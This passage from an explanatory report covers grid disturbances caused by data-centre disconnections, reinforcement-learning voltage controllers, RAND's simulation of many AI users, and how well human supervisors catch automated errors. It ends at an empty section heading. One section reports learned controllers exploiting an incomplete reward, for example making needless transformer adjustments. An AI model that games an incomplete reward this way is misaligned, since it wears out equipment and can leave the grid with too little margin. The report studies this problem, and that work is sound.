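Both rules were simple and sensible on their own. A utility should try to reconnect a line, and a data centre should stop relying on a supply that keeps failing. The trouble came from combining them, and the data centres could have avoided it by counting dips over ten seconds instead of a minute. The six dips came in three widely spaced pairs, so the count would never have reached three.

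The 2024 event did little harm. Frequency rose only to 60.047 cycles per second, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that was raising it. A larger event followed in northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, according to PJM, which operates the largest US grid. This raised the voltage, which made a second group using another 1,099 MW disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by almost 4%. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors recorded the disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

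The second wave resembles the Spanish cascade, because each disconnection pushed the voltage towards the point at which others would disconnect. This time the process stopped after one round. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. The process might not stop as early if the area had twice as many data centres.

NERC had already issued its highest level of alert on May 4, 2026. It had seen large loads disconnect or oscillate within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Its review covered 33,282 MW of data-centre load already in operation. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how facilities accounting for 25,504 MW of that load, or 77%,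 would behave in a disturbance. Planners therefore have no sound basis for saying whether those facilities would disconnect.

The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings and building models of how the centres respond. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions about the actions by August 3, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The first binding federal standards are due by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the most important requirement, that data centres stay connected through brief disturbances, until 2027.

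### Whether better data and settings would be enough

In all these events, the individual devices were easy to understand. A voltage relay, for example, compares one measurement with one number. But people could not foresee how thousands of relays, with settings chosen by different owners for different reasons, would behave together. An engineer could have found the rule about three dips in any of the data centres' control cabinets, but no one at the utility knew to look for it.

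In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia says he thinks the problem and its solution are both familiar. He designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services but was writing in a personal capacity. He describes the 2024 event as a failure to coordinate two protection schemes, the oldest kind of failure in his field. Data-centre companies had copied the same designs from one campus to the next, so their equipment disconnected at the same time, much as cars with the same software make the same mistake. He wants owners to share their settings with grid planners, test their equipment against realistic disturbances and drop the rules that disconnect it after a set number of voltage dips. He also wants utilities to publish how they reconnect lines.

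Texas planners already have a way to encourage this. If they doubt a facility's settings, they assume that it will disconnect during any dip below 75% of normal voltage that lasts 20 milliseconds, and that it won't come back. If the owner can document that the facility performs better, they model it that way instead. Savalia admits that the changes would be expensive, that some would take years, and that some existing equipment can't ride through disturbances at all.

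The European panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the Spanish cascade, and ENTSO-E says its recommendations rely on technology that companies can already install. Some of the danger was known beforehand. After an earlier incident, ACER warned in its *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) that keeping small generators connected was essential. Spain's procedure for voltage control dated from 2000, and the regulator approved a new one only after the blackout. The grid operator blames the regulator for the delay, while the regulator says the existing tools were sufficient, according to Cándido in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*. Whichever of them is right, the failure to act on a known weakness was not a problem of opaque logic.

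Bialek is less optimistic. He agrees that Spain's voltage control was inadequate, but thinks that grids are changing in ways engineers don't fully understand. Heavy spinning generators follow well-known physics, while the behaviour of the electronics that connect solar farms, batteries and data centres depends on their software. The control loops in these electronics can interact and produce oscillations like the one at 12:03, and he expects more surprises that nobody has yet thought to look for.

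The record supports Savalia about past failures. Better settings would probably have prevented the Virginia events and might well have prevented the Spanish blackout. The record is weaker evidence about future failures, because investigators did not work out which settings mattered until after the failures. A complete database in early 2024 would have contained the rule about three dips and the utility's reconnection schedule, but somebody would still have had to think of simulating the two together. Planners need good data to run such a simulation at all.

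### What this implies for opaque AI

A ban on unexplainable controllers would not have prevented any of these failures. The controllers involved when Spain and Portugal blacked out in 90 seconds followed readable rules, so such rules do not guarantee safety. For a grid, knowing how a device will respond to a given voltage matters more than knowing why its designers made it respond that way.

Utilities have hardly ever let learned controllers operate a grid, so the fact that they haven't caused a large blackout doesn't show that they are safe. These controllers could also make the best remedy, modelling equipment accurately, harder to apply. A utility can ask a solar farm's owner for the voltage at which the farm disconnects and put that number in its model. If a neural network made that decision from dozens of readings, the owner would have no such number to give. Planners would need either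 a copy of the network to run in their simulations or a simple external limit that fixed how the equipment must respond, whatever the network's output.

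## Learned controllers on the power grid

Utilities use machine learning mostly for forecasting and planning, and people usually decide what to do with the results. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators said they used AI to plan and manage their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were reluctant to rely on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

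### Forecasts, assistants and a few controllers

ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, has machine-learning models that predict how much energy the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, up to a week ahead. These forecasts don't control any equipment, but a bad one could still do harm. If the batteries held 1,200 megawatt-hours at sunset instead of a predicted 2,000, operators might have too few power stations running. ERCOT lists faster real-time optimisation, which would bring machine learning closer to controlling the grid, only as a possible future use. It says adoption has been slow partly because the models are hard to interpret.

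Several American projects from 2026 are also meant for planning or advice. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes federal funding for tools that support operators in real time and speed up studies of new grid connections. Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch screens thousands of possible connection sites for data centres. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, a Brookhaven scientist says studies that once took months now take minutes. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are working on similar planning problems.

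The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing AI assistants for grid operators in a laboratory control centre. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the assistants could advise on shutting off power during wildfires or keeping it on during a hurricane. Because language models sometimes make up answers, the developers combine learned software with explicit knowledge of grid physics.

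Learned software already does some smaller jobs in a *closed loop*, meaning that it acts on equipment and responds to the result without a person in between. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings to save energy. Some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies. One building's mistake hardly affects the grid, but if thousands of buildings ran the same software, they could all change their demand at once, as the data centres in Virginia did.

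A learned voltage controller had reached a real control centre by 2020. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues) describes a prototype at the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. It exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and could choose an action in under 20 milliseconds. The developers tested it on snapshots of the grid, but they don't state in their summary that it carried out its own actions, so it may only have given advice. In neighbouring Zhejiang, *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) used similar software to adjust planning cases and save engineers work.

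The Jiangsu figures also show that a controller can compute quickly and still be slow to act. In the Iberian blackout, 32 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the total loss of power. A controller that read the grid every five minutes could have missed the entire collapse, however quickly it calculated.

### How a controller learns to correct voltage

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such a controller learns. They used a standard test grid with five generators and 14 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each training round goes as follows:

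1. A simulator changes the demand at random, sometimes removes a line, and calculates the voltages.
2. The controller receives the power flow on every line and transformer, and the voltage and phase angle at every bus.
3. It chooses a voltage setting for each generator, such as 95%, 97.5%, 100%, 102.5% or 105% of the nominal value. Five generators with five settings each allow up to 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.
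4. The simulator recalculates the voltages and gives a reward. The reward is high if every bus is between 95% and 105%, lower if any bus is outside that range, and lowest if the voltages are extreme.
5. If any bus is still out of range, the controller tries again. Its final reward is the average over all its attempts.

Averaging the score over the number of actions encourages the controller to fix the problem in one action. If success earns 100 points and a failed attempt loses 50, a controller that succeeds on its first action scores 100, while one that needs two actions scores (−50 + 100) ÷ 2 = 25. In the eighth round, the controller needed two actions. By the 5,000th, it corrected six out-of-range voltages with one action.

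Diao, Wang and colleagues intended operators to check each action before carrying it out. They also left out the brief changes as the grid moves between steady states, so they did not test how the controller would handle oscillations like those in Spain.

The controller also has to experiment to learn. Even in a late test, it occasionally made a random choice, and one of these forced it to take several more actions to correct the voltages. Engineers can turn off the random choices before they connect the controller to a real grid, but then it can't learn by trying new actions there.

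### When the reward leaves something out

A controller can receive its full reward and still do something its designers didn't want. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, trained three controllers to correct voltage by adjusting 17 transformers. The basic reward did not penalise unnecessary adjustments, so the controllers adjusted an average of 15 or 16 transformers each time. When the team added a large enough reward for leaving equipment alone, two of the controllers averaged 10 or 11 and the third apparently averaged fewer.

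Failing to penalize needless adjustments in a controller's reward mainly wears out equipment, but other omissions could be dangerous. Utilities may want a controller to reduce the power lost as heat in the lines. For a given amount of power, a higher voltage means less current and usually less heat. A controller rewarded strongly enough for cutting losses might therefore keep voltages just below the upper limit, leaving little room for a sudden rise.

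It can also be hard for a learned controller to meet several goals at once. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested learned controllers on data from the East China grid. Three of them corrected every frequency problem but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

Engineers write the controller's reward, so forgetting to penalise overloaded lines is an ordinary design error that a colleague could spot. But engineers usually have to run the controller to find out how the omission will affect its behaviour.

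### A grid it has not seen before

A change in the grid's layout can make a controller's learned response harmful. Suppose a controller has learned to raise the voltage in a town by turning up a nearby generator. If a storm cuts the line between them, turning up the generator will no longer help the town, but it may push the voltage near the generator too high. A controller that has not been trained on this layout might keep turning it up. When Diao, Wang and colleagues first exposed their controller to line failures, it needed more attempts than before. After several hundred rounds of training, it corrected most cases in fewer than two actions.

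Shi and colleagues studied this problem with ISO New England, which operates the grid in six American states. They used three simulated grids:

| Grid | Size | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test grid | 14 buses | Wrong line data |
| Artificial Illinois grid | 200 buses | Wrong line data; loss of any of the ten busiest lines; fewer transformer adjustments |
| ISO New England model | About 1,200 buses, simplified from 21,000 | 20 selected failures of one or two components, then ten new ones |

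To test whether inaccurate grid models would impair a controller, the team trained some controllers on models with the wrong *impedance*, a measure of how much a line opposes current. In the hardest case, every line's impedance was randomly off by up to 20% in either direction. The team then tested these controllers on accurate models. The controllers still corrected the voltages, usually in one action, but they wasted more power than controllers trained on accurate models.

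The controllers also coped with changes in grid layout. On the New England model, a controller corrected every voltage problem in one action, even after ten failures that weren't in its training. The clearest weakness was in one learning method, which limited the controller to 625 fixed combinations of settings. That controller learned more slowly and adapted less well than one that could choose any value in a range.

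These are good results, but they cover only a small part of what could go wrong. The last test had 5,000 scenarios but only ten new failures. Even if the team had picked those ten at random, a perfect score would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the controller mishandling up to 26% of other failures. The simplified model has about 3,400 lines and other connections, so there are nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of failures. A wrong impedance is also an error about equipment that engineers know is there. The study did not test for settings missing from the models altogether, such as the disconnection settings that caused trouble in Spain and Virginia.

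A controller that succeeds in most week-long tests can also have a high chance of failing within a year. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a controller on a single scenario. It then kept a simulated 14-bus grid running for a full week in 965 of 1,000 new scenarios. If every real week carried the same risk, the chance of a year without failure would be 0.965⁵², about 16%. The team, which included an engineer from the Dutch grid operator TenneT, intended the software to advise operators, who could reject a bad suggestion.

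Newer methods have made some progress in handling the grid's layout. *GRIDDPG* adds a network that represents how the parts of the grid connect, and it outperformed the standard version of the same method in three simulated scenarios. Malik's runtime shield also helped on a small grid. But existing methods still struggled with uncertainty, long-term goals and strict physical limits in *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of tests designed with European grid operators.

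Training also depends on good simulators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) found that even an imperfect substitute for a simulator can train a controller well if the substitute obeys basic physical laws.

### RAND's simulation of many AI users

Most of these studies train one controller, or a few that cooperate. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), examines what happens when many separate companies use AI. It adapts a model in which generators decide how much power to produce and *aggregators*, which supply groups of customers, decide how much to take. The whole system's score is the aggregators' total benefits minus the generators' total costs and a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

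At each step, the model picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, unless a communications failure has cut that player off. The player usually chooses the best option but sometimes a worse one. The probability of option *a* is

Pr(*a*) = e^(*T*·*u*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of e^(*T*·*u*) over all available options,

where *u* is the player's payoff and *T* sets how strongly it prefers the best. If *T* is 1 and an option is worth 7 points less than the best one, the player picks it about once for every 1,100 times it picks the best.

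In the main experiment, players with AI could choose from their full range of options, while the others could make only small changes. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each type and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps:

| AI users of each type | How quickly the system improved | How stable it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very slowly | Stable |
| 3 | Faster | Fairly stable |
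| 6, 10 or 12 | Fastest | More runs fell to a much worse state as AI use grew |

A wide choice of output levels helps at first because a generator can move straight to a much better one, but it also allows larger mistakes. Suppose a generator that uses AI jumps from 100 megawatts to 300 when nobody needs the extra power. If the other generators can each change by only 10 megawatts at a time, they need 20 correct moves to restore the balance. If the first generator had the same limit, its mistake would create a surplus of only 10 megawatts, which one move could correct.

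As more players use AI, big mistakes become more frequent. In an invented example, 30 players share 1,000 turns, and each turn by an AI user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful jump. Six AI users would together take about 200 turns and have an 18% chance of making at least one such jump. With 24 AI users, the chance would be 55%. Fewer cautious players would also be left to dampen the effects, and another AI user might make things worse before anyone corrected the first mistake.

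Tapia and colleagues then limited the AI users to small changes too. The system became stable, with a score of about −970,000. That was much better than the bad state's score of about −4.5 million, but worse than the score of about −15,000 when only one or three players of each type had a wide choice. The team suggests that a looser limit might keep the system stable with a better score. In separate experiments, giving AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best option did not cause the same instability.

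The study has serious weaknesses. It used only one decision-making algorithm, and the team could not fully reproduce the original model's results. They also found a second, better state that the original study had not reported, and could not explain why. The text is inconsistent about the number of AI users. It describes fast and fairly stable improvement with six of each type, but the graph it cites is for three, and it elsewhere describes the graph for six as unstable. This makes it hard to tell how much AI use the system could tolerate.

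The result may not be specific to AI either. In the original model, every player already had the full range of options, and the RAND team's version sometimes fell into the bad state too. The simulation mainly shows that large, independent changes can destabilise this system, whether they come from a neural network or ordinary software. It has no overloaded lines or cascades, so the bad state is an economic loss, not a blackout. RAND's public article overstates the result by describing players without AI struggling to make sense of the others' moves, because players in the model don't try to interpret one another. Even so, a limit on how much any one controller can change its output in a single step would be easy to test before many companies adopt AI.

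### Why utilities want it anyway

Operators now prepare many emergency actions by simulating the worst conditions they expect and listing the actions to take in tables. Diao, Wang and colleagues point out that these actions can be too cautious or too risky when the real conditions differ. A learned controller could respond to the actual state of the grid, and do so faster than a person. This becomes more useful as wind and solar power make supply more variable.

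Power lines can safely carry more power in cool or windy weather, but operators have traditionally used fixed, cautious limits. AI weather models could also help operators raise these limits when conditions allow. CSIS estimates that congestion on American lines costs more than $20 billion a year. Opacity is less of a problem here, because the software produces a number that an operator can compare with a thermometer and cap at a safe maximum.

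RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in buildings would more than double energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Shifting demand to cheaper hours would improve reserves but hardly change prices, and automatic control of wind turbines would save almost nothing.

The benefits of AI therefore depend heavily on the task, and also on the alternative. CISA advises companies to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI. Such a technology would probably be enough for switching on Spain's reactors. The case for machine learning is stronger where thousands of devices interact and nobody can write a good rule for all of them.

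### Emergencies missing from the training data

Large grid emergencies are rare, so operating records contain few examples. RAND warns that AI could therefore make erratic decisions in a disaster, and CISA notes that data on unusual safety situations are hard to collect. Developers can simulate emergencies, but only the kinds they know about. A controller trained in early 2024 would probably have had no examples of anything like that summer's data-centre disconnections in Virginia.

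Conventional automation can also fail in unforeseen emergencies, as load shedding did in Spain, but engineers can at least read its rules beforehand.

CISA recommends that companies limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or staff. For example, a utility could disconnect a learned controller whenever any voltage passed 107% of its nominal value. The fallback would then have to take over a grid already in trouble, so engineers would need to test the handover as well as the controller.

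### Updates that nobody notices

A learned tool can change after a utility has thoroughly tested it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from September 2026, explains that a supplier's update to a model can alter the advice operators see without going through the utility's change-approval process. North American utilities keep a baseline record of how important computers are configured, but a model update may not change anything in that record. The supplier could also turn on a new feature in a product that the utility approved years ago.

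After an update, an assistant that used to recommend switching on a reactor when the voltage reached 103% might wait until 104%. Both thresholds might look reasonable to an operator, who would have no obvious reason to suspect a change. When Waymo's cars began passing school buses, its engineers at least knew that they had recently released an update. A utility that didn't know about an update would have a harder time finding the cause of a problem.

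Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy with an interest in this problem, identifies a plausible gap in utilities' controls. But the recent incidents it describes happened outside the utility sector, and its argument isn't evidence that a silent update has already damaged a grid.

Contracts with suppliers can give utilities some of the information and control they lack. CISA wants suppliers to give details of the AI in their products and to warn customers if they find signs that it can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. It also suggests giving operators control over when AI features are on, and asking whether a product can run without a constant internet connection. If it can, a utility could install updates only after testing them.

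A utility could also check for changes itself by running the tool every night on the same set of, say, 1,000 recorded grid conditions. If the tool's advice changed for 30 of them, someone could call the supplier. This would be harder with a language model, whose answers may vary even without an update because developers usually build in some randomness. The check could also miss an update that changed the tool's advice only in emergencies, unless the recorded conditions included similar emergencies.

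## Whether human supervisors catch errors and whether explanations help

Developers of learned grid controllers often say that an operator will check the software's advice. Every other approach to opaque machines also relies on people. Someone has to read an explanation and act on it, or notice that conditions have changed and a good safety record no longer applies. When a car or controller reaches a situation it can't handle, a person often has to take over. These safeguards help only if the person notices the machine's mistakes in time and judges them correctly.

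### Approving, vetoing and answering

A supervisor may have to approve each action, may be able to veto it, or may answer queries from the machine. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. A Patriot battery holds its fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots in automatic mode. A robotaxi that has requested help from a remote assistant waits for the answer, perhaps in a traffic lane.

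The harm from a slow supervisor depends on the job. Slow approval may let an enemy missile through, a slow veto may let an air-defense battery shoot down a friendly aircraft, and a slow answer from a remote assistant may leave a self-driving taxi blocking an ambulance. The remote assistant also can't correct a mistake if the car never sends a request for help with it.

### How much time there is

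To step in, a person has to notice a problem, understand it and act. Suppose that takes two seconds, five seconds and one second, or eight in all. The drone's speed below is also invented, while the last three rows come from real events:

| Situation | Time available | Are eight seconds short enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 15 metres per second, pedestrian 24 metres ahead | 0.35 seconds to start braking | No |
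| Drone at 25 metres per second, 100 metres from its target | 4 seconds | No |
| The same drone, 500 metres from its target | 20 seconds | Yes, if the radio link works |
| Spain, 2025, from the Granada disconnection to the start of separation | 22 seconds | Only if the equipment responds at once |
| Patriot crew facing the Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Yes |
| Ohio, 2003, from the first tree contact to the loss of Sammis-Star | An hour | Yes |

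The car needs 18.75 metres to stop, which leaves 5.25 metres to spare. It covers those in 0.35 seconds, too little time for any supervisor to help, so the software has to make the right decision without one.

The two worst outcomes, at the bottom of the table, happened even though the supervisors had enough time. The Patriot crew used the minute they had and still fired at a friendly jet, and the operators in Ohio didn't know there was an emergency.

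A remote supervisor also has to allow for the delay in the connection. Waymo (2026) puts the median delay at about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. During the half-second round trip to a centre abroad, a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres. This matters little if the car has already stopped and only needs advice, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to brake from another continent. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American companies about their remote staff. Delays varied, and each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

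A driver inside the car has no network delay but may be distracted. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. A car at that speed covers more than 800 metres in 26 seconds. People hurry more in an emergency, but they can grab the wheel before they understand what is on the road. In Tempe, Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, while the safety driver was looking at her phone.

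### The hardest tasks and the least practice

That driver had a job that people do badly, whatever their character. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, mostly with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations, but gets little practice because the machine does the everyday work.

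Manual skill fades without use. An operator who was once good at running a plant may overcorrect after a long period of only watching, and make the process oscillate. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience.

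Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore need an automatic alarm, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Twenty years later, the alarm at FirstEnergy in Ohio failed and nobody there noticed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

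She also saw another problem that applies directly to opaque software. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. An operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. To let operators check the decision itself, designers would have to use methods and speeds that people can follow, even if others worked better. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, at least for slow decisions, but a car would be of little use if it had to drive slowly enough for a person to check each step.

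Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. She thought engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She recommended frequent simulator practice for slower failures. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general problem-solving as well as responses to known faults. Operators get less practice at work as automation becomes more reliable, so a company may have to spend more on training them.

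Her paper argued from other people's studies, and the plants she described are now old. But a 2012 review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at three fields and found the same problems, although the technology had become faster and more reliable. She also noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice, so a remote assistant who answers robotaxis all day should be better prepared than a safety driver watching a car that almost never fails.

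### When people follow wrong advice

An attentive supervisor can still accept a wrong answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines cases from Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence, and concludes that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Case studies start from accidents, though, so they can't show how often people make the right decision.

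Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback.
2. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden.
3. After each answer, most received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.
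4. They could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time when they had the chance. After AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate both AI and their own understanding of it.

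Some of the AI's advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on the AI, not how well they caught its errors. The drop at the top is also based on only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants, the ones who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring errors. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at the easier pictures, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice, and only at cases in which the AI disagreed with the participant:

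| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Participant rejected a correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

This is encouraging for armies, but the study can't show that military training caused the result. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. They were also better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice round. The civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the team adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task is probably not the whole explanation.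 Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

### When people reject good advice

Cadets made the second error in the table, wrongly overruling the AI, about 11 times as often as they wrongly gave in to it, and they did no better than civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the real-life example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

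A supervisor can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of those errors but also overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 99 new errors and raises the total from 100 to 119. If the reviewer overturned only 0.1% of the correct decisions, the total would fall to about 30. Reviewers have to be more careful about overruling software when it is more accurate.

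This calculation treats all errors alike, which would be wrong for weapons. If a person mistakenly refuses to approve a strike on a tank, the army loses an opportunity and may lose soldiers, but if a person mistakenly approves a strike on a bus, civilians die. So an army could reasonably require human approval even if that increased the total number of errors. But on the Vincennes the crew's override killed people, so always giving the human the last word doesn't always protect civilians. A safer rule would let either the person or the machine prevent a shot.

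Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. Reviewers who behave this way might miss the AI's confident mistakes, which most need a second look.

The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people, along with its prediction. Robotaxis already work much like this when they request remote help. The policy depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy and on someone being free to respond. Fact-checkers can review uncertain claims in any order, but many robotaxis may need help in the same minute.

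### When hundreds of cars ask at once

During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to confirm dark traffic lights faster than staff could answer them, according to the company. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that the cars had coped early on, but by evening they had met many more dark intersections and were sending more requests, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

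SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that these stalls lasted two minutes or more. Waymo told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The 1,500 figure may therefore count stalls instead of cars, since one car could stall several times.

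Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for about 3,000 cars. Suppose it had the same number that evening and each request took 30 seconds. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, the last would have waited about six minutes, even if no car in any other city had needed help. One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day, when requests come at different times, but a power cut makes the cars need help at the same time.

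One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, and San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo knew of 62 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, and says that first responders had to move a car in two cases. The transportation authority reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

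The grid failure had thus overloaded the cars' human supervisors, and the cars then got in the way of people dealing with the failure. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". He is right that a larger staff or a better plan might have helped. But the system was designed to have cars ask about dark traffic lights, so the number of requests depended on how many lights were out.

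The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out. More remote staff would not have helped a car that couldn't reach them. An earthquake could knock out networks over a larger area. Cars that rely on remote staff therefore need to be able to get out of the way on their own.

At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to rank problems by urgency, but it couldn't say how many people it had added. It hasn't published how often its assistants told a car to wait at a dark signal when the car would otherwise have gone. If they almost always let the car go, the checks prevented few mistakes and caused most of the delay. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey disclosed how often its assistants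 intervene, so outsiders can't judge this for any of them.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Supervisors may not do better when the machine gives its reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

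An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person who rejects its answer always chooses the opposite one:

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| With an explanation | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85 |

The explanation raises accuracy from 78% to 85%, but the person catches four of the machine's errors instead of six. That would be a bad trade for an officer whose job is to stop the rare wrong strike, though it might be a good one for somebody sorting reviews.

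A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, when they are too simple or take a lot of mental effort to follow. The designs that worked best made people think critically and check the answer for themselves.

One way to do that is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs of this kind with ordinary explanations. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but liked them less. The aircraft experiments also made everyone commit to an answer first. A drone operator whose screen already labels a truck as military can't judge it before seeing the label, so the low error rates at West Point may not apply to that job.

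Explanations also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds. In that time, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres. For fast decisions, an explanation can help only the engineers and investigators who study it afterwards.

### Whether the explanation is true

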